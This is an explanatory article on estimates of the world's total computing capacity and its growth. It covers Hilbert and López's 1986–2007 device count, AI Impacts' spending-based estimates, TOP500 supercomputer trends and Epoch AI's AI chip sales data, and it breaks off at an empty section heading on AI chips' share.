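# The world's total computing capacity and how fast it grows

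## Counting the world's devices, 1986–2007

The world's computing capacity is the number of operations per second that all existing computers could carry out if they all ran at full speed. Researchers have estimated it by counting devices, by working out how much hardware the world's spending could buy, and more recently by adding up sales of AI chips. Their results differ partly because they counted different machines and different operations.

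An operation is one elementary step, such as adding or comparing two numbers. Older ratings of computers mostly use MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is a single command that a processor executes. Ratings of supercomputers, graphics chips and AI chips usually use FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, which count only arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. MIPS cannot be converted to FLOP/s at a fixed rate, because one instruction may involve several floating-point operations or none. A FLOP/s rating also depends on precision, the number of bits (64, 32, 16 or 8) that represent each number. The same chip does more operations per second at lower precision, and on many designs the rate roughly doubles each time the number of bits halves.

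Capacity is how much devices could compute, whether or not they are in use, so a laptop in a closed bag counts in full. The installed stock is all the hardware in existence at a given date, not just that year's purchases, so it depends on how long people keep their old machines as well as on how many new ones they buy.

For a quantity that grows by a steady fraction *r* each year, the doubling time in years is

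*T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *r*).

Growth of 100% a year means doubling every year, and growth of 41% means doubling about every two years.

### How Hilbert and López counted

Martin Hilbert, then at the University of Southern California (USC), and Priscila López of the Open University of Catalonia produced the standard device count. Their 2011 paper in *Science*, *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, estimated the capacity of the world's information technologies between 1986 and 2007. It covered 60 of them, 21 analogue and 39 digital. Most store or carry information, as vinyl records and postal letters do, and the rest compute.

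The world's computing capacity is calculated by multiplying the number of devices of each kind by the speed of one such device, then adding the results for all kinds. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity* (Hilbert and López, 2012), a two-part methods article, uses "performance" for the speed of a single device and "capacity" for the sum.

The devices in use in any year differ in age and therefore in speed, which complicates the estimate. Suppose people bought 100 million PCs with a speed of 1,000 MIPS in one year and 120 million with a speed of 1,600 MIPS in the next. Together they can do 2.9 × 10¹¹ MIPS. Assuming the newer speed for all 220 million would give 3.5 × 10¹¹, a fifth too much. Hilbert and López therefore treated each year's stock as machines accumulated over earlier years, each with the speed typical of its year.

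Researchers can also estimate computing capacity from spending instead of counting devices. In a 2011 study of company servers that Hilbert and López discuss, Short, Bohn and Baru multiplied dollars spent by performance per dollar. Hilbert and López see no theoretical reason to prefer either method. In practice, the choice depends on whether a researcher can find records of devices or spending.

Hilbert and López drew their records from about 1,120 sources, some 300 of them on computing: international databases, hobbyists' and academics' histories of processor speeds, market research, manufacturers' product sheets, and the TOP500 list of supercomputers. Where a year was missing, they interpolated between its neighbours, using a straight line or an exponential curve depending on the process. Where sources contradicted each other, they looked for a reasonable middle value. Where they lacked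 figures for individual countries, they built at least two profiles, one for the rich members of the OECD and one for the rest of the world. *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World's Technological Capacity* (López and Hilbert, 2012) sets out the sources and assumptions in some 300 pages.

An interpolated year cannot show a sudden jump, so year-to-year changes are less reliable than the change over two decades. The two-decade change is so large that a fair amount of error in either endpoint would hardly alter the growth rate.

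### General-purpose computers

A general-purpose computer, in Hilbert and López's usage, is a machine whose tasks the user chooses, whether that means writing a document, watching a film or doing a sum. They count six families:

- personal computers, including laptops
- servers and mainframes
- supercomputers
- videogame consoles
- mobile phones and handheld organisers
- pocket calculators

PCs and phones also contain chips with fixed functions, but in this group Hilbert and López counted only the processors that users direct.

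The table gives their totals for four years. The growth rates and doubling times follow from the totals by the formula above.

| Year | General-purpose capacity (MIPS) | Growth per year since the previous row | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 3.0 × 10⁸ | – | – |
| 1993 | 4.4 × 10⁹ | 47% | 22 months |
| 2000 | 2.9 × 10¹¹ | 82% | 14 months |
| 2007 | 6.4 × 10¹² | 56% | 19 months |

The 2007 total was 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second, which Hilbert and López put in the same range as the number of nerve impulses per second in one human brain.

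The machines that supplied the world's computing capacity changed almost completely. In 1986 pocket calculators had the largest share of general-purpose capacity, at 41%. By 2000 PCs had 86%. Their share fell to 66% by 2007 because videogame consoles had reached 25% and mobile phones 6%. Servers and mainframes made up about 3% that year, and supercomputers never held more than 0.5%. A survey of only supercomputers and server rooms in 2007 would have missed about 97% of the capacity.

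The total grew from 3.0 × 10⁸ to 6.4 × 10¹² in 21 years, a factor of about 21,300. The 21st root of 21,300 is 1.607, so capacity grew by about 61% a year and doubled roughly every 17.5 months. Hilbert and López give the same 61% in the methods article.

The better-known figure, 58% a year, is the growth of capacity *per person*. It is described that way in the body of the *Science* paper, but the abstract gives it as the growth of general-purpose capacity, and USC's press release, *How Much Information Is There in the World?* (2011), gives it as the growth of "worldwide computing capacity". Population growth explains the difference between this rate and the 60.7% growth in total capacity. The paper's storage figures, which appear both as totals and per head, imply about 4.8 billion people in 1986 and 6.6 billion in 2007, or growth of 1.5% a year, and 1.607 divided by 1.015 is 1.58. Using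 58% for total capacity and compounding from 1986 gives 4.5 × 10¹² MIPS for 2007, which is 30% too low, and the error grows if the trend is extended further.

In the *Science* paper, Hilbert and López also divided each year's capacity by the sum of the capacities of all earlier years back to 1977. The resulting percentage is easy to mistake for the annual growth rate. It was roughly 40% until the early 1990s, peaked at 88% in 1998 and then fell to about 60%. By the end of the period, general-purpose computers running at full speed for one year could do about 60% as much computing as they could have done in all the earlier years combined.

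Under steady growth, this ratio equals the ordinary growth rate. If capacity *C* grows by a factor *g* each year, the earlier years add up to *C*/*g* + *C*/*g*² + …, which is *C*/(*g* − 1), and dividing *C* by that sum gives *g* − 1. When growth speeds up, the ratio is lower than the growth rate, because slower growth in the past makes the sum larger relative to *C*. So if the ratio peaked at 88% in 1998, ordinary growth that year must have been at least 88%. That fits the table, where growth averages 82% a year between 1993 and 2000.

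### Application-specific computers

The discussion so far leaves out most of the world's processors. Hilbert and López also counted three kinds of application-specific computer, which, as they use the term, does automated work inside another device. Its user may have preset options but cannot change its logic. Digital signal processors translate between analogue and digital signals in modems, cameras, CD players and phones. Microcontrollers run household appliances and parts of cars. Graphics processing units (GPUs) compute the picture on a screen.

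This inventory is a sample, and Hilbert and López call it the least complete one in the study. The class has no clear boundary. They point out that even a roulette wheel is, strictly speaking, an application-specific random number generator. But they only wanted to show that application-specific machines had more capacity than general-purpose ones. A partial count is enough for that, since any chip they missed would widen the gap.

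The computing capacity of the sampled application-specific devices grew from 4.3 × 10⁸ MIPS in 1986 to 1.9 × 10¹⁴ in 2007. It grew 86% a year, doubling about every 13 months (83% and 14 months per person). Microcontrollers made up 90% of this capacity in 1986, and GPUs made up 97% in 2007. Hilbert and López also added it to the capacity of general-purpose computers. The total rose from 7.3 × 10⁸ MIPS to 1.96 × 10¹⁴, while the share from general-purpose computers fell from 41% in 1986 to about 20% in 1993, 16% in 2000 and 3% in 2007. Naik (2014) reused these shares to describe how the world's computation was distributed, in notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit.

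The study gives two figures for 2007, 6.4 × 10¹² and 1.96 × 10¹⁴ MIPS, which differ by a factor of 30. Which one to use depends mostly on whether a graphics chip counts as a computer. Hilbert and López grouped GPUs with the chips in microwave ovens because a GPU's job at the time was to draw images. They noted, however, that GPUs can do many calculations at once, which made them better than ordinary processors for a range of complex algorithms. The grouping is less useful now because later estimates of computing capacity mostly cover GPUs and related chips. Those estimates are not directly comparable with the 6.4 × 10¹² figure, which excludes them.

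The larger figure is also less certain, because GPUs account for about 94% of it and the industry rates GPUs in FLOP/s. Hilbert and López (2012) converted these ratings into MIPS, as they explain in the second part of the methods article. An error of a factor of two in that conversion would throw off the combined total by almost a factor of two. The FLOP/s ratings also weren't all comparable, because graphics chips of the period worked mainly with 32-bit numbers, whereas the TOP500 list rates supercomputers on 64-bit arithmetic.

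### What a MIPS rating leaves out

Hilbert and López acknowledge that computing is the weakest of their three estimates. For storage and communication they could use Claude Shannon's theory of information, which defines the bit independently of any machine, but computing has no generally accepted equivalent. They write that they used MIPS because it was "imposed upon us by the reality of available statistics".

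Hilbert and López used MIPS as measured by Dhrystone 1.1, a small test program that exercises whole-number and text-handling instructions. They acknowledge the standard complaint that such ratings depend on a processor's architecture and on how fast data move in and out, which makes some designs look better than they are and others worse. The alternatives also had problems. The industry body behind the SPEC tests kept revising them, which rules out comparisons across two decades. FLOP/s was the norm for supercomputers and graphics chips but not for the PCs and calculators that dominated the early years. In the 1980s and 1990s, people recorded the speeds of ordinary computers in MIPS.

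A larger omission is progress in software. Programmers keep finding faster ways to do the same task, so one MIPS could do more in 2007 than in 1986. Hilbert and López corrected for the equivalent effect in storage. They count a megabyte of disk space used for video in 1986 as only 0.017 of a megabyte, because the compression methods of 2007 would have fitted the same film into that much space. A similar correction for computing would require knowing which algorithms run on which devices and how often. They knew of no such statistics, so their computing series covers hardware alone.

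By their estimate, an algorithm that runs twice as fast is worth about 18 months of hardware progress at the pace of those years, so the 61% understates the growth in what people could do with their machines. The size of the understatement can't be determined from this data.

### Installed capacity and hours of use

The totals also measure what the machines could have done, but people left most machines idle most of the time. For general-purpose computers, Hilbert and López estimated "effective" capacity by multiplying each computer family's capacity by the share of the day people spent using it. Effective capacity came to between 5.8% and 9.1% of installed capacity over the two decades, so people owned at least 11 to 17 times as much computing power as they used.

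A computer in use rarely runs at full speed. Someone typing a letter for an hour uses only a tiny part of a PC's speed. Hilbert and López call their measure "gross" for this reason, and they had no data on how hard the processors were working. They add that it gives too much weight to devices that stay on while doing little, such as phones, and too little to supercomputers, which work hard whenever they run.

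Accounting for hours of use considerably changes the ranking of the machines. In 1986, calculators had the largest share of installed capacity, but servers and mainframes provided 89% of effective capacity because few people used calculators all day. In 2007, PCs made up 66% of installed capacity but 52% of effective capacity. Servers and mainframes made up 3% of installed and 11% of effective capacity, and supercomputers 0.3% and 4%. Hilbert and López assumed that enterprise servers were in use about a third of the time, which agrees with the more detailed study by Short, Bohn and Baru.

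Installed capacity can mislead in comparisons between home and professional computers, because it gives a games console under a television the same weight, operation for operation, as a server that runs through the night. It is a reasonable measure of what the world's machines could do in an emergency, but a poor guide to how much computing was done and by whom.

### Attempts to go beyond 2007

The count stops in 2007 because that was the last year for which Hilbert and López could find reliable global statistics. Hilbert has since updated other parts of the study. *Information & Communication Quantity* extends the storage and communication estimates to 2014, and a further update from 2017 covers telecommunication. For computing, his website has only a quick extrapolation to 2011, made to show that Watson, the IBM machine that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, had about 0.001% of the world's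 general-purpose capacity.

The *Interim Report for the Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2020), from the US-based Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and its research partner, the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), extends Hilbert and López's trend in a chart of the world's installed computing capacity from 2010 to 2050. The unit is the ZIPS, 10²¹ instructions per second or 10¹⁵ MIPS. The chart includes no new count of devices, so it is not evidence that the trend held after 2007.

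SIA/SRC themselves doubt that this growth can continue indefinitely, because of the energy it requires. In the processors they examined, the number of instructions per second rises only as about the two-thirds power of the number of bits switched per second. Ten times the instructions therefore take about 32 times the switching, and the energy used per switch has not fallen fast enough to compensate. They estimate that the energy consumption of general-purpose computing is doubling about every three years, while world energy production grows by about 2% a year. Their chart therefore includes a second curve, on which the cost of energy stops capacity from growing. SIA/SRC's *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2021) puts that point at around 2040.

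Even without an energy limit, a projection this long depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. General-purpose capacity grew by 61% a year over 1986–2007 but by 56% a year in the last seven years of that period. Over the 43 years from 2007 to 2050, that difference changes the projected capacity by a factor of four.

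## Estimates from hardware spending, and the TOP500 list as a check

There is no device count after 2007, so the quickest way to estimate later capacity is to extend the old trend. In his 2014 notes, Naik put the world's capacity at 10 to 1,000 zettaFLOP/s (10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP/s). He drew on Hilbert and López but gave no calculation for this range. His figure for the computing people actually did was a hundred times lower, and he called it a "guesstimate".

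The bottom of Naik's range is close to what the earlier growth trend would give. Hilbert and López's combined total grew by an average of 81% a year from 1986 to 2007, when it reached 1.96 × 10²⁰ instructions per second. Seven more years at that rate would give about 1.3 × 10²². The top of Naik's range is about 80 times that figure. In either case, nearly all of the capacity would have to be in application-specific chips, because Naik separately expected general-purpose capacity to be only 15 to 50 times its 2007 level, or 1–3 × 10²⁰. He also noted that running every computer at full speed would take a prohibitive amount of energy.

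### Comparing the cost with gross world product

*Global computing capacity*, first published in February 2016 by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, argued that the world could not have paid for so much hardware. The cheapest hardware the group knew of was GPUs, at about $3 per GFLOP/s (a billion FLOP/s). If a chip lasts three years, each GFLOP/s costs about $1 per year. Maintaining 10²² FLOP/s, or 10¹³ GFLOP/s, would therefore cost at least $10 trillion a year. Gross world product, the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year, was about $80 trillion, so the hardware in Naik's range would have cost between 13% and 1,300% of it.

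If hardware lasted six years, the 13% would fall to about 6%, still more than three times the highest figure for hardware spending that AI Impacts found. AI Impacts argued instead that old machines make up little of the total when capacity grows fast. At 81% growth a year, equipment more than three years old would be only about a sixth of all the capacity ever bought. But AI Impacts concluded that growth had been 25% a year or less, and at 25% the old equipment would be about half.

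AI Impacts' price is a bigger weakness in the test. In September 2014 Nvidia launched the GeForce GTX 980, a graphics card for games, at $549 and with a rated speed of about 4,600 GFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. That is 12 cents per GFLOP/s, a twenty-fifth of AI Impacts' price. At 12 cents, Naik's range would cost 0.5% to 50% of gross world product, not counting the rest of the computer each card needs. The test would still rule out the top of the range, but not the bottom. However, the world did not spend its whole hardware budget on gaming cards, so even the bottom of the range, 10²², may have been too high.

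### AI Impacts' estimate for 2015

AI Impacts then used the same arithmetic to make its own estimate for the end of 2015. It started from annual hardware spending, which it put at $300 billion to $1,500 billion. The range is wide because the market figures were inconsistent. The data company Statista gave $418 billion for 2012 in one place and $987 billion for 2013 in another, and AI Impacts could not explain the difference.

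At $3 per GFLOP/s, $300 billion buys 10²⁰ FLOP/s and $1,500 billion buys 5 × 10²⁰. If hardware lasts three years and people bought the same amount each year, the installed stock is three times as large, or 3 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

AI Impacts thought this estimate was probably too high. People had presumably bought less capacity in 2013 and 2014 than in 2015, and much of the hardware they bought was not the cheapest available. But machines may last longer than three years, and prices had probably fallen since the April 2015 figure, both of which would raise the estimate. AI Impacts guessed that the estimate was, on balance, too high by less than a factor of four, and lowered the bottom of the range to 7.5 × 10¹⁹.

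Growth can account for only a small part of that correction. If purchases of capacity rise by 25% a year, three years of purchases add up to 2.4 times the latest year's, compared with 3 times without growth. If they rise by 61% a year, the total is twice the latest year's. The rest of the correction depends on how far the prices people typically paid were above the lowest price, and AI Impacts had no data on that.

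It then raised the bottom of the range again, to 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, because Hilbert and López's combined total had already reached that level in 2007 and the stock was unlikely to have shrunk since then. The final estimate was 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

This floor is weaker than it looks because it rests almost wholly on the graphics chips in Hilbert and López's least complete sample. Everything else in the 2007 inventory totaled only about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, well below AI Impacts' figure of 7.5 × 10¹⁹ before it applied the floor. AI Impacts also treated an instruction as equal to a floating-point operation, which may not reverse the conversion Hilbert and López used to turn the chips' FLOP/s ratings into MIPS. The true 2007 figure would be higher if the sample missed chips and lower if the conversion was too generous.

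### Did growth collapse after 2007?

These estimates imply that capacity grew by a factor of 1 to 7.5, from 2 × 10²⁰ in 2007 to between 2 × 10²⁰ and 1.5 × 10²¹ in 2015. AI Impacts spread this growth over nine years and got 0–25% a year, but the end of 2007 to the end of 2015 is eight years, which raises the upper figure to 29%. Even 29% is far below the annual growth that Hilbert and López found, which was 61% for general-purpose computers and 86% for application-specific ones. At 61% a year, the 2007 total would have reached about 9 × 10²¹ by 2015, six times the top of AI Impacts' range.

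The 0% appears only because AI Impacts set the bottom of its 2015 range equal to the 2007 total, so it is not evidence of stagnation. The upper figure does need explaining.

AI Impacts was surprised by the slowdown and unsure whether it was real. It suggested that the price of computation might have begun falling more slowly, or people might have cut their spending on hardware because they gained less from it.

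A third possible explanation is that AI Impacts' inputs could hardly have produced rapid growth, whatever happened to the world's hardware. To check whether the 2007 total was affordable, AI Impacts multiplied it by half a cent per MIPS and got $1 trillion, or 1.5% of gross world product. If instructions and floating-point operations are treated as equal, half a cent per MIPS is $5 per GFLOP/s. The price for 2015 was $3, so the calculation has prices falling by only about 6% a year over eight years, while spending stays at a broadly similar share of the economy (0.3–1.9% in 2015).

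AI Impacts now warns at the top of the page that the estimate is out of date and may have been wrong even for 2015, because of new information that it has not yet incorporated and does not specify. The price per GFLOP/s is an obvious candidate, but correcting only the price would make the estimate too high, because the calculation also assumes that people bought mostly the cheapest hardware.

### The 2023 estimate for GPUs and TPUs

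The replacement, AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), avoids that assumption by counting only graphics chips and TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. It leaves out ordinary processors, which the 2015 estimate was meant to include. The best guess is 3.98 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, with a range of 1.41 × 10²¹ to 7.77 × 10²¹.

For GPUs, AI Impacts multiplied three quantities for each year and added up the results:

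capacity = Σ (dollars spent on GPUs) × (FLOP/s per dollar) × (fraction still working).

The spending figures came from consulting firms' estimates of the GPU market for 2017 to 2022. The firms keep their methods behind a paywall, and AI Impacts could not tell exactly which products they counted. It believed the estimates included the graphics processors built into devices such as Apple's. If they did not, the total could be much too low. AI Impacts assumed slow growth for the years before 2017.

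Performance per dollar came from trends that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted in 2022 to a database of GPUs, using speeds in 32-bit arithmetic. The low estimate used their trend for machine-learning GPUs, and the high estimate used their trend for the GPUs with the best performance per dollar.

AI Impacts called its figures for how long GPUs last "highly speculative". Its best guess assumed a mean life of six years with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, so about 98% of GPUs would still work after three years, half after six and 2% after nine. Its low estimate used a life of around three years, based on a study of GPUs in the Titan supercomputer. Its high estimate assumed that every GPU sold since 2010 still worked.

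TPUs account for only 0.7% of the total. Google had reported 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at its data centre in Oklahoma, and AI Impacts extrapolated from that figure to the seven centres that seemed to hold TPUs, reaching 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. AI Impacts added these 16-bit operations to the GPUs' 32-bit ones on the grounds that Google's 16-bit format covers the same range of numbers. The two kinds of operation are not equally demanding, but the TPU share is so small that the mismatch hardly affects the total. The difference in precision would matter much more if the whole total were compared with a count of AI chips' capacity at 16 or 8 bits.

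As a sanity check, AI Impacts compared its estimate of total capacity with the computing used to train PaLM, a Google language model. Training took 2.56 × 10²⁴ operations over 64 days, an average of 4.6 × 10¹⁷ per second, or about 0.01% of the estimated capacity. AI Impacts found this share plausible, but 0.1% or 0.001% would have seemed just as plausible, so the check rules out only very large errors.

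In December 2024 AI Impacts added a caveat that the analysis had not distinguished typical from maximum performance and that its figures were probably maximums. Maximum performance is the right measure of capacity, but it overstates how much work the chips do.

The 2023 estimate supports AI Impacts over Naik, despite any problems with its $3 price. Even the high estimate for GPUs and TPUs in 2023 was below Naik's lower bound for 2014.

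The 2023 estimate is less helpful on growth. The closest comparable earlier number is the graphics part of the 2007 inventory, about 1.8 × 10²⁰. Comparing it with the 2023 best guess for GPUs implies growth of 22% a year, or 14–28% across the range. Either graphics hardware grew far more slowly after 2007 than before, or the 2007 figure is too high when treated as FLOP/s.

### Growth on the TOP500 list

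The TOP500 list is a check that doesn't rely on prices or market reports. Its compilers have ranked the world's fastest supercomputers every June and November since 1993, including only those whose owners submit a result. The list is also nearly independent of the 2007 inventory, because supercomputers contributed almost nothing to that inventory's total.

The ranking uses the High Performance Linpack test, in which a computer solves a very large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Solving *n* equations takes about ⅔*n*³ operations, and dividing that number by the running time gives the speed in FLOP/s. This measured speed is lower than the rated speed. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* gives the combined rated speed of the 500 machines on the November 2025 list as 22.16 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s). TOP500's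 *Highlights* (2026) gives their combined Linpack speed as 14.99 exaFLOP/s, about 68% of the rated speed.

The table shows the combined Linpack speed of all 500 machines, rounded to two digits. The June 2024 figure is from Balci's *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026). The November 2026 figure, 19.57 exaFLOP/s before rounding, is from ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026).

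| List | Summed performance (FLOP/s) | Growth per year since the previous row | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 1.2 × 10¹² | – | – |
| November 2007 | 7.0 × 10¹⁵ | 82% | 14 months |
| November 2013 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 81% | 14 months |
| November 2015 | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ | 30% | 32 months |
| June 2024 | 8.2 × 10¹⁸ | 41% | 24 months |
| November 2026 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 43% | 23 months |

The combined performance of the TOP500 supercomputers grew 60-fold between November 2007 and November 2015, or 67% a year. AI Impacts' estimate of the world's computing capacity implies growth of at most 29% a year over the same period.

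The two rates do not have to match. The list always has 500 machines, so it doesn't reflect growth in the number of computers, and the fastest 500 may improve more quickly than laptops and phones. But the gap is evidence against the idea that computation had almost stopped getting cheaper. If prices had fallen only from $5 to $3 per GFLOP/s, spending on the 500 fastest machines would have had to rise about 36-fold in eight years. It is much more likely that performance per dollar improved faster than AI Impacts assumed. In that case, the slow growth in its estimate comes largely from a 2015 price that was too high, and perhaps also from a 2007 total that was too high.

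Supercomputer growth did slow, but later. The Next Platform says only that it departed from the old trend "many years ago". The TOP500 sums grew by 81% a year until about 2013 and have grown by about 40% a year since. From November 2015 to November 2026 the average was 42%.

### One machine from Shenzhen

The list's growth over a single year can depend on one submission. In November 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) noted that China was known to have several machines above one exaFLOP/s but no longer took part in the list. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that seven months later LineShine, a previously unlisted computer at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, entered at No. 1 with 2.198 exaFLOP/s. Its performance was equal to 15% of the previous list's total performance.

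The sum rose by 25% between November 2025 and June 2026, and LineShine supplied well over half of the increase. Over the next six months it rose by 4.4%, or about 9% a year. It grew by 31% over the full twelve months, and would have grown by 16% without LineShine. Part of the year's growth therefore reflects the timing of disclosure, because the list adds a machine when its owner submits a result, which may be some time after the machine starts work.

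LineShine also shows how much a ranking depends on the kind of arithmetic. It uses ordinary processors and no GPUs. On a companion test that does much of the work at lower precision and then recovers 64-bit accuracy, it reached 7.92 exaFLOP/s, 3.6 times its Linpack speed, and came fourth. El Capitan, the American machine in second place on the main list, reached 16.7 exaFLOP/s, about nine times its Linpack speed. SoftBank's CHIE-4, built around Nvidia's AI chips, reached 24 times its Linpack speed. The TOP500 sum therefore understates AI hardware in particular, because its designers do not optimise for 64-bit arithmetic.

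LineShine reached 0.022 exaFLOP/s on another test, HPCG, which moves data the way many scientific programs do. That was the best HPCG result of any machine, but only 1% of LineShine's Linpack speed. Linpack is closer to a measure of capacity than of the speed scientists get when they run their programs.

### Computers that never appear

LineShine is the most conspicuous machine that was missing from the list. Besides China's national laboratories, The Next Platform names the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois as an absentee, and notes that owners may run Linpack when they test a new system but not submit the result.

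Most commercial AI clusters are missing from the list too. Microsoft's Eagle, which uses Nvidia H100 chips, is in seventh place, but few other companies have submitted their clusters. Submission is voluntary, and *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a Linpack run as "a distraction" for the owner of a private cluster.

The omission is more obvious in the newest list. Only 27 of the 500 systems in November 2026 were new, which TOP500 (2026) calls the lowest number ever recorded "by a wide margin". There had been 45 a year earlier, which The Next Platform already considered weak. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, attributes the low turnover to AI data centres, which are absorbing the chips. The list's organisers similarly say that growth has moved to "AI factories", according to 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*.

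Even with perfect reporting, 500 machines would be a small sample. Their combined speed in June 2024 was about 0.2% of AI Impacts' estimate for GPUs and TPUs a year earlier, though part of that gap comes from comparing measured 64-bit speeds with rated 32-bit speeds. Growth of 42% a year fairly describes the supercomputers that governments, universities and some companies choose to submit, but not AI data centres, whose growth has to be estimated from the chips their owners buy.

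## AI chip sales, AI's share of the total, and where the chips are

Few owners of AI data centres publish how many chips they have installed, but chip suppliers publish their revenue. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, is the most complete public attempt to turn that revenue into a count of chips. Its data start in 2022 and cover AI accelerators, the data-centre chips used mainly to train and run AI models, from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. Epoch AI thinks all other makers together probably account for less than 10% of the world's stock.

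### From revenue to H100-equivalents

For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the company's quarterly revenue from data-centre computing hardware. It splits this among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and divides each part by an estimated average price to get the number of chips. Because the models differ greatly in speed, it then converts them all into H100-equivalents (H100e), multiples of the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024:

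capacity in H100e = Σ (revenue ÷ price) × (chip's rated speed ÷ H100's rated speed).

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 521,000 of its newer B200 chips in the first quarter of 2025. At $37,000 each, they cost $19.3 billion. A B200's highest rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic is about 2.53 times that of an H100, so these sales added the equivalent of 1.32 million H100s.

The other makers disclose less. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's share of Broadcom's AI revenue and works out a TPU's price from the cost of its parts plus a profit margin. For Huawei, it combines analysts' estimates of how many chips were shipped. Most of the resulting 90% intervals for one chip model in one quarter span about a factor of two.

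Two companies have published sales figures that help check Epoch AI's estimates. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that by October the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Because the newer chips are so much faster, the model undercounts the combined computing capacity by almost 0.9 million H100e. Epoch AI took Huang's statement into account when it set the prices for the older chips, so the match for that generation is not independent evidence. For Amazon's Trainium2 chip, Epoch AI first estimated 2.5 million units, but Amazon then disclosed 1.4 million, which made the estimate about 0.7 million H100e too high. Errors of this size matter for a single company's share but change the world total by only about 5%.

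Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, but this hardly affects the total because the stock is so new. The chips in its database from 2022 and 2023 add up to 1.6 million H100e, so even scrapping all of them would have reduced the stock at the end of 2025 by only 8%.

The delay between sale and use matters more. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may then sit unused until a building or power is available. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters but notes that there is little detailed evidence. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it happened "within weeks". Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that, of the roughly 20 million H100e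 sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million would have been running if the lag was one quarter and about 12 million if it was two.

### Size and growth of the stock

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that release to 8 January 2026. Its data ran only to about October 2025, while the later figure of 20 million includes the rest of the year. The first three totals in the table are sums of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips as of late January 2026.

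| End of | AI chips sold since January 2022 (million H100e) | Growth over the year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | – | – |
| 2023 | 1.6 | 5.6× | 5 months |
| 2024 | 6.9 | 4.4× | 6 months |
| 2025 | about 20 | 2.9× | 8 months |

The growth figure for 2023 is too high because the count starts in January 2022 and leaves out older chips. The 2024 figure is also slightly too high because the data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only that year. Nvidia's chips make up more than 60% of the total.

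Epoch AI's best-known growth figure is 3.3× a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7× to 4.1×), which means doubling every seven months (six to eight). The figure is a trend fitted to the amount of AI computing capacity sold each quarter, although Epoch AI describes it as the growth of the world's total. Growth has not been steady, so sales and total capacity have grown at different rates.

The newer *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown by about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that growth may have slowed further since 2024, but that the evidence isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. The 3.3× average therefore includes a one-off surge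 in 2023, and 2.5× better describes recent growth. That is still far faster than the TOP500 list's growth of 42% a year.

Chips sold in 2025 account for about 13 million H100e of the stock. If sales in 2026 were 2.5 times as large, they would add about 32 million and bring the total to roughly 50 million by the end of the year. This extrapolation agrees with Li's estimate in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total 8-bit capacity has recently grown 2.6× a year.

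Li's main finding is that the world's chip capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6×, while the chips' rated speed grew 2.6×. Running a finished model, called inference, often depends on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory, which the H100e unit doesn't measure. Epoch AI considers the unit most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit.

### The stock in operations per second

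An H100 is rated at 1,979 teraFLOP/s (about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) in 8-bit arithmetic, half that in 16-bit, and 67 teraFLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit.

| Precision | One H100 (FLOP/s) | 20 million H100e (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 4.0 × 10²² |
| 16-bit | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 2.0 × 10²² |
| 32-bit | 6.7 × 10¹³ | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

Going from 16 to 32 bits cuts the H100's speed by a factor of 15 instead of two, because most of its speed comes from circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and do not work at full 32-bit precision. Nvidia offers a compromise format in which the chip rounds 32-bit numbers before multiplying them and reaches about half the 16-bit speed.

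The 32-bit total also assumes that every other chip slows down as much as the H100 does, but many slow down more. The B200 is two and a half times as fast as the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic but only slightly faster in 32-bit, so the true 32-bit total is probably below 1.3 × 10²¹. The 16-bit figure is the most useful for AI, and counting only the chips that were probably running lowers it to 1.2–1.6 × 10²².

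### AI chips' share of the world's capacity

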